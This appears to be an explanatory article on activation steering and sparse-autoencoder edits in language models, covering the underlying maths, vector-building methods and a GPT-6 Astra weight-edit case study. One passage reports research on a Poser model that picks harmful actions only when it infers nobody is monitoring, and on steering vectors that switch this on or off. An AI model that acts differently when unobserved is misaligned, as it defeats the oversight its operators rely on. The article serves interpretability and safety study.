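# Steering Vectors and Sparse-Autoencoder Edits: Two Ways to Change a Generative Model's Activations

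## Directions inside a generative model

A generative model is a neural network that produces text, images or other data. People usually control one through its input or by training it further. Anyone who runs the model can also change its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers call this activation steering or activation engineering. It can make a language model's output more cheerful, less toxic, or more focused on weddings.

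One common way to edit a model's activations is to add a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers. Another is to use a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rebuilds each activation from a few active units out of a large set. The operator turns one of those units up or down and writes the change back into the model. Both methods depend on the idea that a direction in activation space can represent something a person would recognise.

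### From tokens to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Most language models are transformers. Most work on steering relies on the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. A final step, the unembedding, converts the last vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

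The layers do not replace the vector they receive. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back. If h₀ is the embedding of a token and o₁, o₂ and so on are the outputs of the successive layers, then after L layers the vector is

h_L = h₀ + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_L

This running sum is the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Most edits target its value for one token at one layer, an activation written h.

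Because the residual stream is a sum, an edit at one layer affects the output in two ways. Suppose someone adds a vector v to the residual stream just after layer 10. v remains a term in the sum, so it reaches the unembedding directly and shifts the scores. It also changes the input to layer 11, which changes o₁₁, then o₁₂, and so on through the later layers. This second effect can be much harder to predict because the later layers are not linear.

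Attention also carries the edit to other tokens, but only to later ones. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the word "bar", which can mean a place that serves drinks or a piece of metal. If two sentences both begin with "The bar" and only later words show which meaning is intended, the model's activations at "bar" are the same in both, because a causal mask hides the later words. An edit at one token can therefore change the activations at that token and the ones after it, at every layer above the edit. Once the model has produced a word because of the edit, that word is part of the input for everything that follows.

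Later layers may still remove some or all of v. Elhage and colleagues note that information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer actively deletes it, and they saw hints that some neurons and attention heads delete information by reading it and writing out its negative.

### A direction, in two numbers

If a model's activations had only two entries, each activation would be a point on a plane, such as h = (3, 1). A direction is an arrow of length one, such as u = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of h and u measures how far h lies along u. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, which here is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

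Adding 2u to h gives a new activation of (4.2, 2.6). Its dot product with u is 4.6, which is 2 more than before. Its dot product with (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to u, is still −1.8. Adding a steering vector is the same operation on vectors with more entries.

With more entries, the individual axes stop being informative. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and the model would behave as before. So there is no reason to expect entry number 412 to mean anything by itself. Meaning could instead lie in directions, and a single activation has components of different sizes along thousands of them at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an activation with large components along directions for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid"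 and "peak", and perhaps "Matterhorn" too.

### The linear representation hypothesis

That directions do carry meaning in this way is the linear representation hypothesis. A concept, in what follows, is any property an edit is meant to add or remove, such as a topic, a tone or a behaviour; most papers say "feature". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put the hypothesis as a formula. Each concept i has its own direction Wᵢ and, on a given input, a value xᵢ, and the activation is the sum

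h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The direction represents the concept, and the length along it represents the concept's intensity. If there is a direction for cheerfulness, an ecstatic sentence should produce a much larger multiple of it than a mildly pleasant one.

The hypothesis requires only that the network store its answer linearly. Working out that answer, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic, may take many layers of complicated processing. Elhage and colleagues also give a reason to expect linear storage. A typical layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a concept stored along a direction in one step, while a concept stored in some other form would need several. This convenience makes the hypothesis plausible, but it doesn't prove that trained networks work this way.

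In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which networks represent every concept along a direction, from a weak one, in which they represent some concepts this way. The strong version is false, since researchers have found exceptions such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is very hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the concepts it covers. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name the model, the layer, the concept and the data.

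Whether linear classifiers can read a concept from a model's activations can depend on how the concept is defined. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello and tried to read the state of the board from its activations with linear classifiers. The classifiers were 62–75% accurate at telling whether a square held a black or a white stone, but accuracy rose to 99% when they classified stones as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The activations encoded the stones linearly by owner rather than by color, the concept a person would have thought of first.

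A substantial fraction of the work that Lee and colleagues reviewed takes the hypothesis for granted to justify a tool, such as steering vectors or sparse autoencoders. They counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

### Superposition

A space with d dimensions can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions. A language model presumably needs to represent far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that networks do this by storing concepts along directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

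Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a very small network trained to compress five concepts of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were usually all present together, the network gave each of the two most important concepts its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them, in two pairs that each pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

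In the pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so one concept at full strength gives each neighbour a false reading of about 0.31. The network can tolerate this interference only because two neighbours are rarely present together. The two arrows on the far side get negative readings, which the network's final step sets to zero. Spaces with many dimensions can hold far more concepts with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, these were toy networks trained on artificial data, and the researchers who built them wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise to real ones.

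Overlap between directions matters to anyone who edits activations. If an activation again has just two numbers, with "cat" as the direction (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8), then adding two lengths of "happy" also moves the activation 1.2 along "cat". Whether this does any harm depends on how later layers read "cat". *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses the same pair of concepts to show that the direction that reads a concept can differ from the direction that writes it. Here a reader for "cat" could use (1, −0.75), which gives 1 on the "cat" direction and exactly 0 on the "happy" direction, so the overlap would do no harm.

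Linear readers cannot cancel every overlap once there are more concepts than dimensions, but they can keep the errors small if few concepts are active at a time. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k of m concepts are active at once, linear readers can recover every value to within a fixed error using a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m, and that this number cannot be much lower. For a fixed k, the number of concepts a layer can hold therefore grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Doubling k roughly quadruples the dimensions needed. Non-linear readers would need only about k log(m/k) dimensions.

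Researchers now disagree about whether real networks rely on superposition as heavily as once assumed. The main evidence had been neurons that respond to unrelated things, most famously one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, blames the mixed responses in that network on its architecture and on weak tools for studying it, and reports that ordinary design improvements make 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. For language models, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as those of sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in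 at most about 1% of sampled cases.

These findings challenge the claim that reading a network requires training a second one. They challenge the idea of directions much less, because they concern neurons inside the MLPs, and each of these neurons adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. The same two researchers describe this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) and call such a neuron a "context-gated steering vector".

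### Prompting, finetuning and editing

People usually change a model's behavior by prompting or finetuning it. Prompting changes the input tokens but not the weights. Finetuning trains the model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights for every later input. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) lists the weaknesses that led people to look for alternatives: users can get around both methods with jailbreaks or further training, the results depend on data quality, and neither method gives much insight into why the model behaves as it does.

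Editing activations changes h during the computation and leaves the weights and the prompt unchanged. The operator can adjust the strength of the edit, apply it to only some tokens, or switch it off mid-sentence. Editing requires access to the running model's internals, which customers of a commercial chatbot usually do not have.

Adding a steering vector can be close to finetuning. Many layers already add a constant vector, called a bias, which is part of the weights. A steering vector added at every position works the same way, so Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) speak of "virtual bias terms" in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Someone who always left the vector on could store it in the weights and call the result a very small finetune.

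Turner and colleagues also suggest that editing might produce behaviour that prompts cannot. They imagine a model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. None of its training text was both eloquent and mathematical, so perhaps no prompt could make it write eloquent mathematics, but an edit might activate both abilities together. This is only a thought experiment, and in Wu and colleagues' tests, plain prompting steered better than every other method.

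### A short history

The idea predates current language models. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that arithmetic on word vectors could give meaningful results. Subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding "woman", for example, gives a vector close to "queen". The effect was less reliable than its fame suggests. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one. By 2016 Larsen and colleagues, and separately White, were doing something similar with image generators. They could put a smile on a face by shifting along one direction of the latent space, the space of vectors from which such a generator makes its pictures. Early attempts on language models needed an optimisation for each new vector or a separate classifier for each attribute. In 2023 Turner and colleagues needed neither.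 They subtracted a model's activations on the word "Hate" from its activations on "Love", and added the difference while the model was completing the phrase "I hate you because". This changed the continuation from an insult to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

In the same year, researchers applied sparse autoencoders to language models to try to undo superposition. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained them mainly on the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained an autoencoder on eight billion samples to split the activity of a one-layer transformer's 512 MLP neurons into 4,096 units. Both groups mainly wanted to understand the models, though Bricken and colleagues wrote that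 a good decomposition would also allow predictable changes to a network's behaviour.

When Cunningham and colleagues edited a model, they multiplied the change they wanted in each chosen unit by that unit's direction and added the result to the residual stream. This looks much like using a steering vector. Yet Wu and colleagues found sparse autoencoders much less effective than simple steering vectors at changing a model's output, and Jørgensen and Hansen later closed much of that gap by choosing and labelling the units differently. Are these two methods, or one method with two ways of choosing a direction? Do they fail for the same reasons?

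## Building and applying a steering vector

Writing out both edits exactly helps show whether they are the same. Steering, the simpler of the two, requires a direction v associated with the concept and a rule for changing activations with it. The many methods for finding v can give noticeably different directions on the same data.

Suppose a model's activations have only two entries. Two texts that contain the concept produce the activations (2, 1) and (4, 1), and two texts without it produce (1, 1) and (1, 3).

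### Subtracting activations

The cheapest method needs only two prompts:

v = h(prompt with the concept) − h(prompt without it)

Turner and colleagues did this with "Love" and "Hate", padding the two prompts to the same number of tokens and subtracting the activations at one layer, position by position. But v then contains everything that differs between the two prompts, not just the concept. In the example, (2, 1) − (1, 3) gives (1, −2) and (4, 1) − (1, 1) gives (3, 0), two directions that are 63 degrees apart.

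Averaging over more examples reduces the noise. The result is the difference in means, or DiffMean:

v = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)

Here the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), so v = (2, −1). Averaging the two differences above gives the same vector, because the order of averaging and subtracting doesn't matter.

Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced for Llama 2, is DiffMean on carefully matched pairs. Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter of the answer that doesn't. The method takes the difference between the activations at that letter, which cancels out most of what the two texts share. Wu and colleagues used less closely matched data, with 72 texts that contain each concept and 72 that don't. GPT-4o mini wrote the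 texts with the concept, while the model they planned to steer wrote the others, so their vectors may also contain some of the difference between the two models' writing.

Averaging removes accidental differences between the contrasting examples but keeps systematic ones. In *Edits Without Abilities*, Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 edit a small model that takes both images and text. For visual maths problems, Claude built a "be concise" vector from long replies and short rewrites of them. The vector also made the small model skip its reasoning, and the model's practice score fell from 0.266 to 0.141. Claude then fixed the contrasting examples and made the edit depend on the input. The new edit scored 0.043 higher than the unedited model on held-out practice problems, but accuracy on a separate test fell from 24.8% to 17.1%. Hennara and colleagues attribute this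 drop to shorter replies leaving out reasoning that harder questions need.

### Principal components and probes

Zou and colleagues' linear artificial tomography (2023) also starts from differences, but does not average them. In Wu and colleagues' version, the method pairs up all the examples at random, subtracts one activation in each pair from the other, and scales every difference to length one:

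δ = (hᵢ − hⱼ) / |hᵢ − hⱼ|

The steering vector is the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most. Scaling the differences keeps a few very large ones from dominating. With random pairing, about half the pairs contrast two texts of the same kind, so the method relies on the concept being the largest source of variation in the data. Because v and −v fit the differences equally well, someone also has to check which one adds the concept.

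With only four examples, the direction depends heavily on how they are paired. Pairing (2, 1) with (1, 1) and (4, 1) with (1, 3) gives two differences whose best-fitting line through the origin runs along (0.85, −0.53). Swapping the partners gives (0.96, −0.29). DiffMean, scaled to length one, is (0.89, −0.45), which lies between them.

Wu and colleagues also tried the first principal component of only the examples with the concept. In the toy data this is (1, 0), because (2, 1) and (4, 1) differ only in their first entry. This component is the direction in which texts with the concept differ most from each other, so it may have little to do with the concept itself.

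A linear probe is a classifier that uses a single direction w. It estimates the probability that the concept is present as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−h·w))

Training adjusts w until P is high on tokens from texts with the concept and low on the rest. The operator then uses w as the steering vector. The gradient of the score h·w with respect to h is w for every h, so moving along w raises the score fastest on every input. *WAQS* (2026) criticises the assumption, made by this and most other steering methods, that a flat boundary separates activations with the concept from those without it, so that one fixed direction works for all of them.

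A probe is trained to tell the groups apart, which is slightly different from describing how they differ. In the example, the dividing line that leaves the widest gap between the groups is vertical, so a classifier that maximizes the gap would use (1, 0) and ignore the second entry, even though the groups differ in it on average.

### Training a vector on the output

None of these methods tests what adding v does to the model's output. Gradient descent can optimise for that directly. The model's weights stay fixed, and the entries of v are the only numbers that training may change. In the simplest version that Wu and colleagues tested, training maximises

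Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), computed with h + v in place of h

where x is a prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of a response that contains the concept.

A vector v trained only to make good examples more likely may not make them less likely when subtracted. Cao and colleagues (2024) therefore trained their vector on pairs of opposed responses, so that adding it should make one response more likely relative to the other, and subtracting it should do the reverse. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) later used a similar two-way objective, training vectors both to promote a concept and to suppress it.

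A steering vector can also be trained without example responses. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) used reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. Each run started the vector at zero and trained it at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, leaving the other layers unchanged.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one vector w both to detect a concept and to produce it. Each token gets a detection score aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ·w). During training, the method averages the k highest scores in the text and uses that average as the steering strength:

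hᵢ' = hᵢ + (average of the k highest scores) · w

The training loss has two terms. The first is the usual language-modelling loss on responses that contain the concept, computed with this edit applied. The second penalises every score outside the top k, which pushes w towards directions that give most tokens low scores.

### Vectors from a single example

These methods need a collection of examples, which isn't always available. A model might misbehave only on rare inputs that nobody has found yet. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) optimised vectors to make a model produce a chosen text. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* later tested whether a vector trained on one prompt would work on others. Its vectors raised the probability of a target text, lowered it, or raised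 the probability of one text while lowering that of another.

One of their tests used a model from Poser, a collection that Clymer and colleagues built to study deceptive behaviour. The model chooses harmful actions in role-play scenarios only when the prompt implies nobody is monitoring it. The researchers trained each vector at layer 10 on a single prompt where the model behaved well. Adding the best vector switched the model to the harmful choice on 93.4% of the prompts where it normally behaved well. Subtracting it switched the model to the benign choice on 83.4% of the prompts where it normally did harm.

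Subtracting the vector wrongly changed only 1.1% of the benign choices, but adding it wrongly changed 15.9% of the harmful ones. In Poser, contrastive activation addition had used only prompts on which the model behaved well, and the resulting vector produced harmful choices whether it was added or subtracted.

These figures are for the best vector, and results varied a lot with the training prompt. The median vector of length 15 still did well. The researchers suggest trying each vector on a few validation prompts before relying on it.

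Another of their tests shows how hard it can be to say whether a vector has worked. If someone starts Gemma-2-2B's answer with "Albert Einstein is best known as a musician", the model tends to continue with "Just kidding!" and then correct itself. Steering removed the "Just kidding!", but the model still switched to the correct facts without comment, so it was unclear whether the behaviour was gone. The researchers measured how improbable various continuations were under the base version of the model. Sticking with the false claim was far more improbable than suddenly switching to the truth, so the steered text was less abnormal than it looked.

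Other methods need no examples of the concept. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand look for directions at an early layer that have the largest effect on a later one. The layer-to-layer Jacobian is the matrix that describes how small changes at the earlier layer alter the later one, and its top right singular vector is the direction with the greatest effect. Finding several such directions takes about 15 forward passes (runs of the model). The operator has to try each vector to learn what it does. One search for a particular behaviour with MELBO, an older method of this kind, produced 32 vectors, two of which did what its developers wanted.

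Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, instead built a vector from a few words that describe the behaviour. He took a published tool that relates the activations of Qwen3-1.7B to the words the model is likely to produce, and ran it in reverse. The method worked well for writing in capitals, but was brittle for complex behaviours that a few words do not capture.

### Adding, subtracting and ablating

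With v in hand, the simplest edit is addition:

h' = h + a·v

The steering strength a sets how far the activation moves. If a = 0.5 and v = (2, −1), the activation (1, 2) becomes (2, 1.5). A negative a subtracts the vector, which moves the activation away from the concept.

Subtraction removes the same amount from every activation, including those that never had the concept. Taking v from (1, 2), the average without the concept, gives (−1, 3), which is unlike any of the four examples. Directional ablation avoids this by measuring how much of v the activation contains and removing exactly that:

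h' = h − (h·v / |v|²) v

For h = (3, 1), the dot product h·v is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5, and |v|² is also 5. Ablation therefore subtracts v once, with no strength to choose, and leaves (1, 2). The new activation has no component along v, so a second ablation would change nothing.

In this example, ablation took the average activation with the concept exactly to the average without it, but only by chance. Ablation sets the component along v to zero, which isn't necessarily its value in ordinary text without the concept. If all four activations had a first entry larger by 2, v would still be (2, −1), but ablation would take the new average with the concept, (5, 1), to (1.4, 2.8), while the average without the concept would be (3, 2).

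Ablating a component at one layer also doesn't stop later layers from writing it back into the residual stream. Keeping it out requires ablating it again after every later layer that might write it, or changing the weights that write it.

### Layer, position and strength

The choice of layer matters because a concept can take many layers to compute. An early edit may come before the relevant direction represents the concept, while a late edit leaves few layers to act on it. There is no formula for the best layer. *VERS* (2026), a method for steering reasoning models, edits at a layer about 70% of the way through the model. A common approach is to try several layers and keep the one that works best on held-out examples.

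The choice of token positions matters both when building the vector and when applying it. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) found that, with existing methods, a subtle change in how they extracted a concept's direction could make a concept that had seemed impossible to steer completely steerable. Their method uses the model's attention to choose which tokens to extract the direction from.

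Turner and colleagues added their steering vector at the start of the prompt and relied on attention to spread the effect to later tokens. Contrastive activation addition edits every token after the user's prompt. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, VERS edits only the paragraph boundaries in the model's reasoning, and only after the model has produced 256 tokens.

A strength means little without the length of the vector. Doubling v and halving a gives the same edit, so Wu and colleagues scale their DiffMean vectors to length one. Activations also differ in length, and VERS allows for this by making the change proportional:

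h' = h + α|h|N

where N has length one. At α = 1, the setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the added vector is as long as the activation itself. Using the toy v scaled to length one, that would take (1, 2) all the way to (3, 1).

In practice people find the strength by experiment, because too small a value has no effect and too large a value makes the text incoherent. Wu and colleagues generated responses to ten instructions per concept at a range of strengths, chose the strength that worked best on half of the instructions, and scored it on the other half.

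### Strength that depends on the input

Addition and ablation are both cases of a more general edit:

h' = h + a(h)·v

For addition, a(h) is a constant. For ablation, it is −h·v/|v|², so the edit is largest where the concept is strongest. Many other rules are possible, such as editing only the tokens whose dot product with v falls below a threshold.

A particularly useful choice is to make the strength linear in the activation, a(h) = s·h, where a second vector s determines how strongly to push along v. With s = (0, 0.25), the activation (1, 2) gets a strength of 0.5 and moves to (2, 1.5), as before. The activation (3, 1), which already has the concept, gets a strength of only 0.25 and moves to (3.5, 0.75).

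An edit of this kind can become part of the model's weights. Suppose a matrix W produces the activation from some input z, so that h = Wz. Then

h' = Wz + v(s·Wz) = (I + v·sᵀ)Wz

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and v·sᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢsⱼ. Replacing W with (I + v·sᵀ)W gives the same result without any edit while the model runs. In the example, I + v·sᵀ has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.75). Multiplying it by (1, 2) gives (2, 1.5) again.

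The weights change by v·sᵀW, a rank-one matrix, so the change can only add some multiple of v, whatever the input. Conversely, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes a rank-one weight change b·aᵀ as a steering vector b with an input-dependent coefficient, a·z. *Steer2Edit* uses this equivalence to turn an existing steering vector into separate rank-one changes to individual attention heads and MLP neurons.

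In a transformer, W produces only one of the terms in the residual stream, so the strength of an edit to W depends on that layer's output, not on the whole stream. A constant steering vector can't be built into W and needs a bias.

### GPT-6 Astra's weight edit

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could improve a small language model by editing its weights without gradient training. The model was Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often repeats the same few lines of reasoning until it runs out of tokens. Astra changed 0.016% of the small model's weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The paper presented this as a new way to optimise networks, called "weight-space programming".

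Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit is equivalent to activation steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. Honnibal (2026) pointed out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that, in addition to working from the raw weights, Astra wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems.

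In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) reconstructed the edit step by step. Astra wrote four short pieces of productive reasoning and a looping version of each. It averaged the activations over the looping texts, subtracted the average over the productive ones, and scaled the result to length one. This method, called DiffMean, gave a "loop direction" u.

Astra then edited the last matrix W of the MLPs in layers 15 and 19. The columns wⱼ of such a matrix are the fixed vectors that the MLP's neurons add to the residual stream. Astra changed columns according to

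wⱼ → wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u

At α = 1 this is directional ablation of everything the edited columns write. At α = 6 it multiplies their component along u by −5, so neurons that used to push the model towards looping now push it away, and harder. In terms of the formula above, v is −αu and s is u. Barry lists Astra's trials on practice problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
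| All columns, α = 1 | 33% |
| All columns, α = 2 | 43% |
| All columns, α = 3 | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |

Each trial used a fresh batch of problems, so small differences in the table may be noise. But the direction clearly mattered, and reversing the component worked better than removing it. The final edit used the 64 columns in each layer that wrote the most along u on looping text. Finding u took Astra 15 minutes, and choosing the columns and α took about 8 hours.

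Accuracy also rose from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 21.0% to 62.3% on IFEval, which tests instruction following. On MATH-500, the share of answers that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens fell from 93% to 33%.

In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) measured how much the edit's strength varies with the input. The 64 neurons in layer 15 write 56% more along u on text that loops than on text that finishes, and those in layer 19 write about 42% more. The edit reverses what these neurons write, so it is stronger when the model is looping. On looping text, the edit reduced the cosine between the residual stream and u at layer 15 from 0.214 to 0.065.

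If the edit is steering, its two vectors can be improved separately. Wang and colleagues kept Astra's direction but trained the vector that sets the strength, which made the edit more effective. Barry chose the strengths by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. The constraints required a strong push on looping tokens and almost none on productive ones. The resulting edit changed only eight columns per layer, and the model scored 51.7% on MATH-500 with it, compared with 50.9% with Astra's edit in the same tests. An edit in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) changed one column of one matrix, so a single neuron set the strength. According to Syed, it raised the score on MATH-500 by 29.45 points.

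Wang and colleagues also found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially more effective direction than Qwen's own output. Barry's results suggest a smaller difference. A direction from the model's own text scored 47.8% on MATH-500 and was slightly better than Astra's direction on IFEval. But Barry fitted new strengths for each direction, which may have compensated for a weaker direction.

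The strength may not need to depend on the input at all. Syed trained small sets of the same Qwen model's weights by gradient descent on the model's own correct answers. The training concentrated on channels (inputs to a weight matrix) whose values hardly change from token to token. If such a channel always has a value close to μ, changing its column of weights by Δ adds about μΔ to the matrix's output at every position, which is a constant steering vector. The model's linear layers have no biases, so they otherwise have no parameter for storing such a vector.

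Syed checked this by adding three constant vectors to the unedited model, one in each of the first three layers. On 96 problems, the model scored 45.8% with the vectors, 42.7% with the weight edit they were meant to imitate, and 11.5% with neither. Placement mattered here too, since writing all three vectors into the first layer through a single column gave only 20.8% on the full set of 500 problems.

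Which edit scores higher depends on how many tokens the model may use to think. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, an edit of 1,398 weights that Syed trained by gradient descent scored 39.5% on MATH-500, and Astra's edit scored 6.7%. With a limit of 32,768, Astra's scored 52.1% and Syed's 45.7%. Adding a larger version of Syed's edit to Astra's gave 49.7% at full strength, where the model stopped thinking too soon, and 62.2% at half strength. Syed chose half strength from three values using the test problems, so 62.2% is probably a little too high, but quarter strength also gave 59.8%.

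All these gains start from a very low baseline. The unedited Qwen model scores 41.0% with its thinking mode switched off, so much of the improvement comes from removing the loops. Astra's edit scores higher than that, but it uses about 22,000 tokens per answer. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's edits barely changed the score. Hennara and colleagues found the same limit with Arabic handwriting, which their model reads poorly. Claude calculated that even a perfect boost to the model's preferred token would raise the probability of the correct token only from 0.269 to 0.30.

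## Editing the latents of a sparse autoencoder

Training a sparse autoencoder produces thousands or millions of directions, and people then try to work out what each one represents. In most methods for building a steering vector, people start with a concept and then look for a direction to match it.

### Encoder, decoder and training

The autoencoder has two layers. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of numbers f, and the decoder turns f into an approximation of h, written ĥ:

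f = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·f + b_dec

Each entry of f is the value of one latent, which most papers call a feature. f has many more entries than h, but almost all of f's entries are zero for any one token. Column i of W_dec is the decoder direction of latent i, the vector that the latent adds to ĥ for each unit of its value. The reconstruction error, h − ĥ, is the part of h that the decoder does not reproduce.

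The function σ produces the zeros. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. JumpReLU also sets positive numbers to zero if they fall below a threshold, which is learned separately for each latent. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero.

This example uses the two-number activations from before, with "cat" as the direction (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8), and adds a third latent, "dog", with the direction (−1, 0). The encoder takes the dot product of h with (1, −0.75) for "cat", (0, 1.25) for "happy" and (−1, 0) for "dog", then subtracts 0.25 from each result. For h = (3, 1) this gives 2, 1 and −3.25, which ReLU turns into f = (2, 1, 0). If b_dec is zero, the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8), and the reconstruction error is (0.4, 0.2).

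Training looks for weights that rebuild activations accurately from few latents. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimised the average of

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ |dᵢ|

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second puts a price on every active latent, and λ sets how high that price is. Without the factor |dᵢ|, training could lower the penalty by halving every fᵢ and doubling every dᵢ, which would leave ĥ unchanged and make nothing sparser. The JumpReLU autoencoders that Jørgensen and Hansen used have a penalty on the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values. TopK needs no penalty, because it fixes the number of active latents directly.

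This loss has no term for concepts and no single best solution. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained TopK autoencoders on a small model, Pythia-70M, from three random starting points. The runs shared fewer than 2% of their working latents by a strict test of similarity. A small penalty on large weights raised this to about 35% but also removed roughly 90% of the latents. So two people who train autoencoders on the same model can get quite different directions to choose from.

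### An edit, step by step

Templeton and colleagues' procedure has become a common way to edit a latent. In the toy example, an operator who wants to turn "happy" up to 5 would do the following:

1. Run the model as far as the autoencoder's layer and encode the activation. Here (3, 1) gives f = (2, 1, 0).
2. Decode f and record the reconstruction error, (0.4, 0.2).
3. Change the latent, which gives (2, 5, 0).
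4. Decode the changed list, which gives (5, 4).
5. Add the reconstruction error back, which gives (5.4, 4.2).
6. Put this in place of h and run the remaining layers.

The edit moves h by (2.4, 3.2), four times the "happy" direction. Templeton and colleagues made this kind of edit at every token position, for every input.

Without step 5, encoding and decoding would change the activation from (3, 1) to (2.6, 0.8) even if the operator left every latent alone. The loss can be large in real models. The autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to about a third of it was in the error. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives a formula for its edit that passes on only the decoder's output. This makes it harder to tell whether a change in the text comes from the chosen latent or from the missing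 error.

### Clamping, adding, rescaling and zeroing

Step 3 can take several forms. One is clamping, used by both Templeton et al. and Jørgensen and Hansen, which sets the latent to a chosen value regardless of what the encoder computed. The encoder never produces negative values, but the chosen value can be negative, in which case the decoder subtracts the latent's direction.

Another option is to add to the value the encoder computed. Arad and colleagues add a multiple of the highest value that any latent reaches on the prompt. Jedryszek and Crook skip the encoder and use the decoder direction as a steering vector, adding five times that direction to the residual stream while the model generates its answer.

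Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce the Claude results on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They call their edit clamping but describe rescaling: the new value is the old one plus the old one times a coefficient. The four edits can agree on one token and differ on the next:

| Edit | A latent at 0 becomes | A latent at 1 becomes | Described by |
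|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 5 | 5 | 5 | Templeton and colleagues; Jørgensen and Hansen |
| Add 4 | 4 | 5 | Arad and colleagues |
| Rescale with coefficient 4 | 0 | 5 | Ronge and colleagues |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0 | Templeton and colleagues |

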